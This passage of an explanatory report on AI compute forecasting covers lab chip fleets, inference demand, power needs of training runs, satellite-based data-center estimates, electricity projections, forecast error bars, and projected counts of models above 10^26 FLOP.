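| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute from the company's statement that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Each H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so that capacity could power 1.3 million H100s. A newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so a fleet of only GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales, which gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly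 spent on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

The evidence for Anthropic's capacity is weaker. The estimate depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor with reasons to distort the number, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. By the memo's figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on computing. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap. Epoch AI allowed for a larger error in this estimate than in OpenAI's own figure.

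OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute, depending on how long installation takes. Even with the Google and Meta labs included, the share was probably under half. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and companies running openly available models probably used much of the rest.

### How the chip estimate has held up

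The world's supply of compute has grown about as fast as the 2024 study projected. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, within the 1.9x to 2.9x implied by the study's assumptions. Quarterly additions had grown about 6x in 2023, when demand for H100s surged after the success of ChatGPT.

The 2.5x figure also matches the product of the growth rates for capital spending (about 1.7x a year) and chip performance per dollar (1.49x a year). If spending stopped rising, additions would grow only about 1.5x a year.

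Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. Nvidia was also between chip generations, and by July 2026 it hadn't recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI reported in November.

The study was right about which parts would be scarce. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 percent of advanced processor production. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 120 percent a year over the two years to the end of 2025, when it reached 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. That growth was above the top of the study's range.

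AI chips now take nearly all of the packaging and memory, so producers can supply more only by building new capacity. Processor wafers could still be diverted from other uses, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that these too have been in tight supply since 2023, so AI companies would have to outbid phone makers and others. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

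The study's median implies a world stock of about 380 million H100-equivalents in 2030, because 100 million would be 26 percent of it. The stock tripled in 2025, so chipmakers added about 13 million that year. If additions keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will pass 380 million early in 2029, so the forecast of total supply looks slightly low so far.

The share going to one training run was the weaker part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it on the chips Google owned, but DeepMind seems to have used only about a tenth of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 11 percent, split roughly evenly between serving users and research. If OpenAI had put all its research chips into one run, it would have used about 5 percent of the world's compute for that run, a fifth of the share the study assumed. With that share, the study's median for chips falls from 9×10²⁹ to about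 2×10²⁹ FLOP, no higher than the estimate for all four limits combined.

### Competition from users

The study's assumption that training would get 80 percent of a developer's chips has also proved too high. *AI in 2030* found that large developers had been giving 60 to 80 percent to inference. User demand appears to be growing faster than the supply of chips, so training's share could shrink.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how many tokens the world's stock of GB200 and GB300 chips could produce. These chips made up about 40 percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. The forecasters assumed that every chip ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with published weights, and adjusted the chips' theoretical speeds to match 111 real tests of the model's predecessor. They estimated that the chips could produce about 20 billion tokens a second in response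 to short requests, but only 500 million with the very long inputs that AI agents often process.

Demand was harder to estimate. One method assumed that every programmer who used AI daily would want as many tokens as employees at Meta and Apple used, or could use. This gave 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The world could therefore meet demand for short requests easily but might already be short of capacity for agents.

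The growth rates are more worrying for developers. Token use at Google and across the industry had been growing about 10x a year, while capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4x. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. Li later estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6x in a year, which is closer to the growth in token use but still below it.

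These figures are an imperfect measure of the need for chips, because a token from a small model takes far less computing than one from a large model. If users shifted to small models, token use could grow faster than the need for chips. Prices are better evidence of a shortage. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and May, although chips normally get cheaper as they age.

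More demand from users doesn't have to mean smaller training runs. Epoch AI argues that developers do best when they use similar amounts of compute for training and inference, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer. In its example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could get the same results with 10 for each, cutting its total from 101 to 20. The argument assumes that developers can keep reducing inference compute by training more. Inference can still compete with training in the short run, when a company has a limited number of chips.

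### How long the largest run can outgrow supply

If runs don't get longer, a run that grows faster than the world's stock of compute must use an increasing share of it. The time until it reaches the largest possible share is:

years left = log(largest possible share ÷ share today) ÷ log(growth of the run ÷ growth of the stock)

*AI in 2030* gives a training run a starting share of 2.5 percent of the world's stock of AI compute. If the run's compute grows 4.5x a year and the stock grows 2.3x, that share would reach the 2024 study's 26 percent in three and a half years, in early 2029, and 100 percent by early 2031. If one developer can spare at most 5 percent, the share would reach that limit in about a year.

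A developer can raise that last limit by taking chips away from inference or by acquiring more of the world's supply. OpenAI acquired more of the supply in 2024 and 2025, when its compute grew about 17-fold. A run confined to the largest data center has little room to use a much larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI found that the largest site's compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about as fast as the world's stock has grown. New Carlisle, a former record holder with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, has only 3.5 percent of the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. By November 2026 the largest site was SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI, but the world's stock had grown too, so a run would still need several sites working together to use a much larger share.

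The stock's growth rate also makes a large difference, and estimates of it vary. The 2.3x in *AI in 2030* matches an older Epoch AI estimate that covers only Nvidia's chips since 2019. Emberson's broader count gave 3.3x. If the stock grew at that rate, a run growing 4.5x a year would take about seven and a half years to go from 2.5 to 26 percent.

If no developer has trained a model larger than Grok 4, the largest run's share has fallen since 2025, to around 1 percent. The table shows the share that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need at the start of 2030. It assumes that the run takes 20 million H100-equivalents and that chipmakers add about 33 million in 2026, 2.5 times as many as in 2025.

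| Yearly growth in additions after 2026 | World stock at the start of 2030 | Share needed for 2×10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 860 million | 2.3% |
| 1.9x | 460 million | 4.3% |
| 1.5x (flat spending) | 290 million | 7% |

Chip supply therefore looks unlikely to prevent such a run, even if spending stops growing after 2026. A developer might still be unwilling to commit that many chips for about five months. The first row requires far more money than anyone has promised. If Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft kept raising their combined capital spending 1.7x a year, it would rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to $3.6 trillion in 2029, or roughly a tenth of the US economy.

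## Projecting electricity demand

Power was the tightest of the four limits in the 2024 study of scaling to 2030. To see whether a training run is feasible, forecasters convert its FLOP into megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions of watts), then estimate the power one developer could get. Since 2025 they have also been able to compare their forecasts with satellite images of data centers.

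### From FLOP to gigawatts

The conversion takes one line:

power = training compute ÷ (run time × utilization × efficiency)

Dividing compute by run time gives the average speed the chips must reach, and dividing that speed by utilization gives the peak speed the cluster needs. Efficiency, measured in FLOP/s per watt, has to account for the power used by the whole building. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, the rest of the server roughly doubles a chip's power use, and cooling and other building equipment add another 10 to 30 percent. Epoch AI assumed 1,700 watts per H100 in its 2024 study.

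Llama 3.1 405B is a good test of the formula. Meta trained it with 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP in 72 days. At 40 percent utilization and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, that would require about 15,300 H100s and 26 megawatts of power. Meta actually used 16,000 H100s, which need 27 megawatts.

The study's run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 is about 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again. An H100 cluster gets about 5.9×10¹¹ FLOP/s per watt, so the 2030 cluster would get 4.7×10¹². Epoch AI also expected runs to last three times as long, or 216 days (18.7 million seconds):

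2×10²⁹ FLOP ÷ 18.7 million seconds ≈ 1.07×10²² FLOP/s

1.07×10²² ÷ 0.40 ≈ 2.7×10²² FLOP/s at top speed

2.7×10²² ÷ 4.7×10¹² FLOP/s per watt ≈ 5.7 billion watts

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts. By comparison, all US data centers used about 20 gigawatts on average at the time, and the factories that use the most power, such as aluminum smelters, need around 1 gigawatt.

The power a training run needs depends heavily on how long it lasts. Epoch AI later concluded that frontier runs had settled at around two months. If the 2030 run lasted 72 days, like Llama's, it would need 17 gigawatts.

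### How much power one developer could get

Epoch AI thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, enough for training runs of 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus that could reach 5 gigawatts. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said there were places for a 1-gigawatt site but finding one for 5 gigawatts would be hard.

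A developer can get more power by spreading a training run across several regions. To estimate how much, Epoch AI started from the roughly 40 gigawatts of capacity that US data centers had in 2024. Growth of 15 percent a year would raise this to about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. The study assumed that one run could use 26 percent of that, or about 8 gigawatts, the same share it assumed for chips. Its full range was 2 to 45 gigawatts, enough for a run of 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP.

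The range is wide partly because the power left for AI is a small difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew 10 percent a year instead of 15, only about 11 gigawatts would be left for AI, compared with 60 if it grew 20 percent.

The estimate for AI now looks much too low. In January 2026 Epoch AI likened the power capacity of the world's AI chips to New York State's peak demand, about 31 gigawatts. If 72 percent of that capacity was in the United States, as customs records suggest, American AI capacity was already around 22 gigawatts, and the study did not expect it to reach 30 until four years later. Some of the chips had not yet been installed, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. But the study also overestimated the share of capacity that one training run could use, so the two errors partly offset each other.

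Developers have also found ways to avoid waiting for a grid connection. At least three of the seven US sites in Stargate, a $500 billion project to build data centers for OpenAI, will have their own gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The 2024 study projected that a developer could add a lot of gas or solar power within three to five years, and that the power infrastructure would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips.

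### The forecasts of 4–16 and 9 gigawatts

EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the growth in power instead of starting from a particular run:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

If training compute grows 4x a year, while training runs get 26 percent longer and chips get 40 percent more efficient each year, the power needed for training grows about 2.27x a year, close to the measured rate of 2.2x. GPT-4's cluster needed about 22 megawatts. The 100,000 H100s that xAI used for Grok 3 needed about 150 megawatts, and xAI used at least that many for Grok 4.

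The forecasters assumed that each year until 2030, compute would grow 3.6x to 4.9x, efficiency 1.33x to 1.52x and run length 1.1x to 1.2x. They drew many random combinations from these ranges, and in the middle 80% of the results, power grew 2.2x to 2.9x a year. The largest run's power demand would rise from around 100 megawatts in early 2025 to 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

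*Trends in AI Supercomputers* used a simpler method, extrapolating from past growth. The power needs of the leading clusters had doubled about every 13 months since 2019, and the largest, xAI's Colossus, needed 300 megawatts in March 2025. If that trend continued, the largest cluster would need 600 megawatts in June 2026, 1 gigawatt in June 2027 and 9 gigawatts in June 2030.

Although 9 is within the range of 4 to 16, this agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right, because the forecasts are of different quantities. One is the power a training run uses, and the other is the size of a cluster, which may do several jobs at once. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the computing speed that the largest training runs needed.

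### Why the range is so wide

The fourfold range comes from compounding. Annual growth of 2.9x is only about a third faster than 2.2x, but after five years the difference is a factor of four. A perfect measurement of today's power use would not narrow the range.

The upper half of the range also depends on the questionable assumption that developers will add chips faster to make up for training runs lengthening more slowly. EPRI acknowledged that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute, in which case power would grow at close to its historical rate and reach only the bottom of the range. The effect of more efficient chips is also uncertain, because developers may use the savings to train larger models.

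In producing this range, the forecasters did not model whether utilities could deliver the power, and they assumed that compute would keep growing at its historical pace. Four gigawatts is therefore a low estimate of demand if scaling continues, and demand could be lower if it doesn't.

A 10-gigawatt training run would probably need several sites. Google has reportedly linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart, and it trained Gemini models in more than one metropolitan area. Distance slows communication between chips, but bandwidth would be easier to obtain than power. The 2024 study estimated that data links between sites could handle runs of at least 3×10²⁹ FLOP if they kept improving at their usual rate.

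### Measuring data centers from satellite images

Companies seldom say how much power a data center uses at a given time. Since November 2025, Epoch AI has published estimates based on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its database began with 13 American sites and now covers 96, which hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute (90 percent interval, 30 to 79 percent).

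AI chips produce so much heat that most data centers have large cooling units outside or on the roof. Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of unit, count the fans and measure them. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products then gives the cooling capacity of each unit, as Epoch AI explains:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment needs. Facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. Confusing the two can shift the date when a site "reaches a gigawatt" by months.

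At a Google data center in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

Permits also help where images are unclear. Data centers usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, which lists the generators' number and size. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, although this is becoming less reliable at the largest sites. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

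Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. But the analysts had adjusted the model using the same figures, so the comparison is not an independent test.

Larger mistakes are possible when the equipment is unfamiliar. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans. Dates are uncertain too. Without other evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished.

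Outsiders have few other estimates to check against. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to businesses, and that Epoch AI's public method doesn't explain in detail how to read the images. The two groups don't always agree. Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

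### How fast the largest sites have grown

The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or about 2.3x a year. The difference implies that computing per watt improved about 40 percent a year, which matches the trend for leading AI chips.

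The faster trend is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year.

Power at a single site has grown faster than *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected. The paper's extrapolation was 600 megawatts in June 2026 and 1 gigawatt in June 2027. New Carlisle reached about 700,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, which corresponds to roughly 1.1 gigawatts, so it passed 1 gigawatt more than a year earlier than projected. By November, it had 1,037 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), or about 1.24 gigawatts including cooling.

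Construction plans suggest slower growth after this. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks, by planned size, is Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is expected to have 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If Fairwater is the next big increase in the record, the record will take about 16 months to double. Doubling every ten months, as in the trend, would bring it to around 3,600 megawatts by then. The fastest sites take about a year to build, so developers could still announce and finish another large one in time, but Epoch AI's reviews of known projects found none that would keep growth above trend.

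The plans are still consistent with the older extrapolation. Including cooling, Fairwater would need about 2.7 gigawatts, more than the 2 gigawatts projected for June 2028. To reach 9 gigawatts two years later, the record would have to grow about 1.8x a year, slightly slower than it did from 2019 to 2025. But a 9-gigawatt site would be nearly seven times as large as any now operating.

The forecast of power demand for the largest training run is harder to grade. Its growth rate of 2.2x to 2.9x a year, starting from 100 megawatts in early 2025, implies roughly 450 to 750 megawatts by December 2026. Several sites could power such a run, but no developer has disclosed a run of that size.

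### Planned dates and actual ones

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast when five sites would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power. The last column below converts the IT power in Epoch AI's latest list to facility power, using its default multipliers.

| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Facility power in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1.24 GW |
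| xAI Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.32 GW |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.76 GW |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Under 0.6 GW |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 1.15 GW |

Three of the five have passed a gigawatt, probably all three behind schedule. New Carlisle was about two months late. In April, Colossus 2 had half the computing capacity it has now, so it was at least two months late and perhaps five. Abilene had four of its eight buildings running in April, and in June Epoch AI expected the other four to be running around November.

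The estimates themselves can change substantially, as they appear to have done for Meta's Prometheus site. In June Epoch AI listed it as the world's largest site by computing capacity, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. By late November it was no longer in the top five, although the fifth-largest site had only 637,000. Meta is unlikely to have removed that many chips. More likely, Epoch AI revised its estimate or defined the site's boundary differently.

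Delays are common across the industry. The research firm Sightline Climate found that more than a quarter of 110 data center projects due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Up to 11 gigawatts due in 2026 showed no sign of construction in February, though building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline also counted more than ten new proposals for state moratoriums in one month. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the company SynMax used satellite analysis to find several major American projects likely to miss their deadlines by over three months. The companies involved denied the finding.

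Most of these projects are late rather than canceled. Sightline knew of only nine cancellations, and almost 6 gigawatts of new capacity opened in 2025, a record that 2026 was on course to beat. Forecasters will expect too much capacity too soon if they count every announced project, and too little if they treat every delayed project as canceled.

Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) concludes that operators will use 25 percent of the power planned for proposed sites above 100 megawatts. The institute, which advises data center operators, expects developers to build half of these sites, and half of those built to reach their planned power. The 25 percent figure is probably too low even if both estimates are right, because multiplying them counts a site that reaches 80 percent of its planned power as using none.

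Forecasters who add up announcements can also count the same capacity twice. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt project. A forecaster who kept OpenAI's original plan and added Microsoft's would count those 900 megawatts twice.

Utilities face the same problem with requests for grid connections. A developer looking for a site may apply in several places and build in only one. If each utility includes the request in its own forecast, the same data center is counted several times in the national total.

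### Earlier forecasts of data center electricity

Forecasters have overestimated computers' future electricity use since long before the AI boom. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8 percent of US electricity, and that half the grid could be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, found that the 8 percent estimate was about eight times too high. One reason was that Huber and Mills had assumed a typical PC and its accessories used 1,000 watts, several times the actual figure.

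Their projection also underestimated how much more efficient computers would become. In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues, including Koomey, estimated in the journal Science that the world's data centers had used 205 terawatt-hours in 2018, only 6 percent more than in 2010. (One gigawatt running for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours.) Computing had grown about 6.5-fold over the same period, so a forecast that assumed electricity use would grow in proportion to computing would have been too high by a factor of about six.

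Masanet and colleagues explained how data centers had avoided using more power. Newer servers did more work per watt, and software let one machine do jobs that had been spread across several mostly idle ones. Companies also moved work from small server rooms to large data centers with much better cooling.

Some of these savings, such as those from closing a server room, can happen only once. Google's data centers now use just 9 percent more power than the computing equipment inside them, so better cooling could save little more. AI chips keep getting more efficient, but spending on them has grown much faster than their efficiency.

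The years of flat demand led forecasters to the opposite error, projecting too little growth. In 2016 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that American data centers would use about 73 terawatt-hours in 2020, barely more than in 2014. They used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, more than twice as much as in 2018 and 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. The projection was reasonable for the kinds of computing that existed in 2016, but it did not allow for a new use that would fill data centers with high-power chips.

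### Projections since 2024

Once demand was growing again, the laboratory projected in 2024 that data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7 to 12 percent of US electricity. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence*, published in May 2024, gave lower scenarios of 4.6 to 9.1 percent for 2030. Its highest scenario assumed growth of 15 percent a year, which only continued the rate at which demand had doubled from 2018 to 2023.

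Two years later, EPRI raised the range to 9 to 17 percent, making the new minimum roughly equal to the old maximum (Blanford, *Powering Intelligence*). In Virginia, where data centers already use more than a fifth of the electricity, the new range for 2030 is 39 to 57 percent.

Measured consumption has changed much less than the forecasts. EPRI put data centers' share of electricity use at about 4 percent in 2023 and at 4 to 5 percent in its 2026 update. The higher projections therefore rely mainly on what companies are building and planning, so delays and duplicate requests can affect their accuracy. But annual statistics are slow to reflect recent growth, and the largest sites opened in the past year.

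The International Energy Agency's world projection is similarly hard to evaluate. In 2025 it estimated that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and that AI accounted for about 15 percent of that, or 62 terawatt-hours. It expected the total to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or growth of about 15 percent a year.

The satellite data offer a rough check on this. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database have 19.6 gigawatts of facility capacity, and Epoch AI reports that average use at such sites is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. At that rate they would use 100 to 140 terawatt-hours a year, about twice the agency's 2024 estimate for all AI data centers. If these sites hold 46 percent of the world's AI capacity, the total is about 43 gigawatts, which would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year.

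Adding the 350 terawatt-hours that data centers used for other purposes in 2024 gives a total of about 610 terawatt-hours a year. Steady growth toward the agency's 2030 figure would have reached roughly 590 by now. The closeness of the two figures supports the projection only weakly, because uncertainty about Epoch AI's coverage alone could put the total anywhere from 500 to 750. Other uses have probably also grown since 2024.

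EPRI and Epoch AI's 2025 projection for AI alone looks too low. EPRI assumed 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and growth of 60 to 70 percent a year, which would bring the total above 100 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity would need to grow only about a third a year from 43 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to reach 100 gigawatts by then.

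## Attaching error bars and grading forecasts

Most projections come with a range, and several of the ranges described so far turned out to be too narrow. Forecasters who fit a line to past data usually report only how uncertain they are about its slope. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows 5x a year, with a 90 percent interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, 4x a year compounds to about 1,000-fold growth and 6x to about 7,800-fold. Even that range assumes a constant growth rate, so it doesn't cover the chance that the rate will change.

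Fitting a line also assumes that deviations from it are temporary. If this year's largest training run is three times above the line, the forecast for next year's is still on the line. But a company that has built an unusually large cluster still has it a year later. A random walk with drift is often more realistic. It assumes that each year's growth is an average rate plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up, so a forecast starts from the latest value instead of from the line.

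### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such a forecast should be:

variance of the error ≈ K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate average growth, and K is the standard deviation of yearly growth in natural logs. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which gets multiplied by the number of years.

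Suppose that K is 0.5 and a forecaster uses ten years of data to look four years ahead:

0.5² × (4 + 16/10) = 1.4

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 1.18, so the 95 percent range extends 2.3 log units in each direction, or a factor of 10. Uncertainty about the growth rate alone would give a factor of only 3.5. Even unlimited past data would only narrow the range to a factor of 7.

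Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost records for 53 technologies, including beer, solar panels, transistors and DNA sequencing. They repeatedly estimated a trend from five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with time at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula implies. This is probably because years when costs fall unusually fast or slowly tend to be followed by similar years. Correcting for this correlation, using the strength that best fitted their data, widens the range in the example from a factor of 10 to about 20.

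Some of the trends broke during the period, and the measured errors include those breaks. But the researchers started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop, so the tests may make the method look somewhat better than it would have been in practice.

Agreement between two forecasting methods is less reassuring than it seems. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. When one was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

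### Error bars for the largest training run

A forecaster can roughly estimate K for compute from the record for the largest known training run. This record was about 2×10²³ FLOP from 2017 to 2019, then rose to 3×10²³ in 2020, about 1.2×10²⁴ by the end of 2021, 5×10²⁵ in 2023 and 5×10²⁶ in 2025. It has no known increase in 2024 or 2026. If the change from 2021 to 2023 counts as one two-year step, average growth is 2.4x a year and K is about 1.0.

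By that measure, the record is more erratic than any of the 53 technologies. DNA sequencing had the highest K among them, 0.83, and improved at almost the same average rate. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic. Extending their two fitted curves to growth of 5x a year gives a K of 0.7 or 1.2, though that growth rate is about twice the fastest in their data.

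With nine years of data and a K of 1.0, the 95 percent range is a factor of about 8 either way after one year and more than 100 after four. Average growth from Grok 4 would give about 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP in December 2030, with a range from roughly 10²⁶ to 2×10³⁰. The bottom of that range is impossible because a record can't fall. The top equals the most generous estimate of what power supplies would allow in 2030. A forecaster could reasonably cut the range at both ends, but it would still span more than two orders of magnitude.

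This K is probably too high for the underlying trend, because even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three, and undisclosed runs can make steady growth look like a pause followed by a jump. But even half that value, a K of 0.5, would have helped earlier forecasters. With nine years of data, it gives error bars of a factor of 7 either way after three years, wide enough to cover the sixfold miss in the 2022 compute projection.

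### Forecasting how many models pass a threshold

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed various amounts of training compute. It used six inputs, three of which varied between scenarios.

| Input or result | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cluster for the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
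| Of these, models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Price-performance | 1.3x a year | Same | Same |
| Length of the largest run | 100 days, growing 13% a year | Same | Same |
| Spread of compute across models | As in 2010 to 2024 | Same | Same |
| **Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027** | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| **Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

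Cluster cost, price-performance and run length determine the compute of each year's largest run. The forecasters then assumed that other models would be distributed below it much as in the past, after adjusting the number near the top. They drew the assumed number of models at random from this distribution and counted how many exceeded the threshold.

They also asked 13 Epoch AI staff to forecast spending on the largest run in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. The scenarios roughly matched the average answers. This checks whether the scenarios reflect the staff's judgment, but it isn't independent evidence. The forecasters had chosen one input of the aggressive scenario mainly to agree with an earlier staff forecast.

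In the draft median scenario, the largest cluster in 2030 cost about $300 billion. When the forecasters added up the electricity needed for all models, not only the largest, the total was implausibly high. They cut the cost to $200 billion, and cut the aggressive scenario's from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Training would then need about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, half of the 100 gigawatts they expected all the world's AI data centers to have. The aggressive scenario would still need 700 gigawatts. This kind of check adds a limit that past data on models can't show. However, the 100-gigawatt limit was itself a forecast, and it now looks too low.

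The median spending figure also doesn't match its description as a continuation of growth at 3x a year. At that rate, spending would grow from $3 billion in early 2025 to $200 billion by late 2028. Reaching $200 billion at the start of 2030 requires growth of only about 2.3x a year. The discrepancy matters less for the count above 10²⁶ FLOP than for higher thresholds, because by 2030 most models above 10²⁶ would be well below the frontier.

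The number of models near the frontier is the most important input in the first few years. Later, the total number of models and the spread of compute among them matter more. Using the spread from an unusual year instead of the whole period can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

Each scenario's 80 percent interval reflects uncertainty in only the three inputs that are the same in every scenario. Epoch AI gave no probabilities for the scenarios. A grader who finds 15 models above the threshold in January 2027 can therefore report that the median forecast was twice the actual count, but not how surprised the forecasters should be.

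### The backtest and a rival forecast

To test the method, Epoch AI fitted it to data up to 2022 and predicted how many models released in 2024 would pass each of four thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of 5 models. With data only up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. Epoch AI took these results as some assurance that its forecasts to 2030 are roughly right.

The test was easier than the real forecast because it extended the trend in compute directly, instead of calculating compute from spending and prices, and covered only one target year. An average error of five models is also hard to interpret without knowing how many models passed each threshold. It would be small for a threshold that 50 models had passed, but it is half of the 10 models forecast to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026.

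Kumar and Manning (2025) had published a similar forecast a month earlier in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1x a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4x, from a detailed forecast, and 6.3x, the historical growth in total training compute, with the lower figure weighted three times as heavily. They assumed that 40 percent of compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that.

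They then divided the training compute among models. In past data, about 90 percent of each year's total went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, about 9 percent went to models in the next factor of ten down, and so on. The largest single run used 10 to 75 percent of the total, and they assumed it would use 5 to 50 percent in the future.

| Date | Epoch AI, models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Kumar and Manning (90% interval) |
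|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10 | 7 (3 to 11) |
| Start of 2027 | About 30 | 24 (12 to 38) |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | 47 (27 to 81) |

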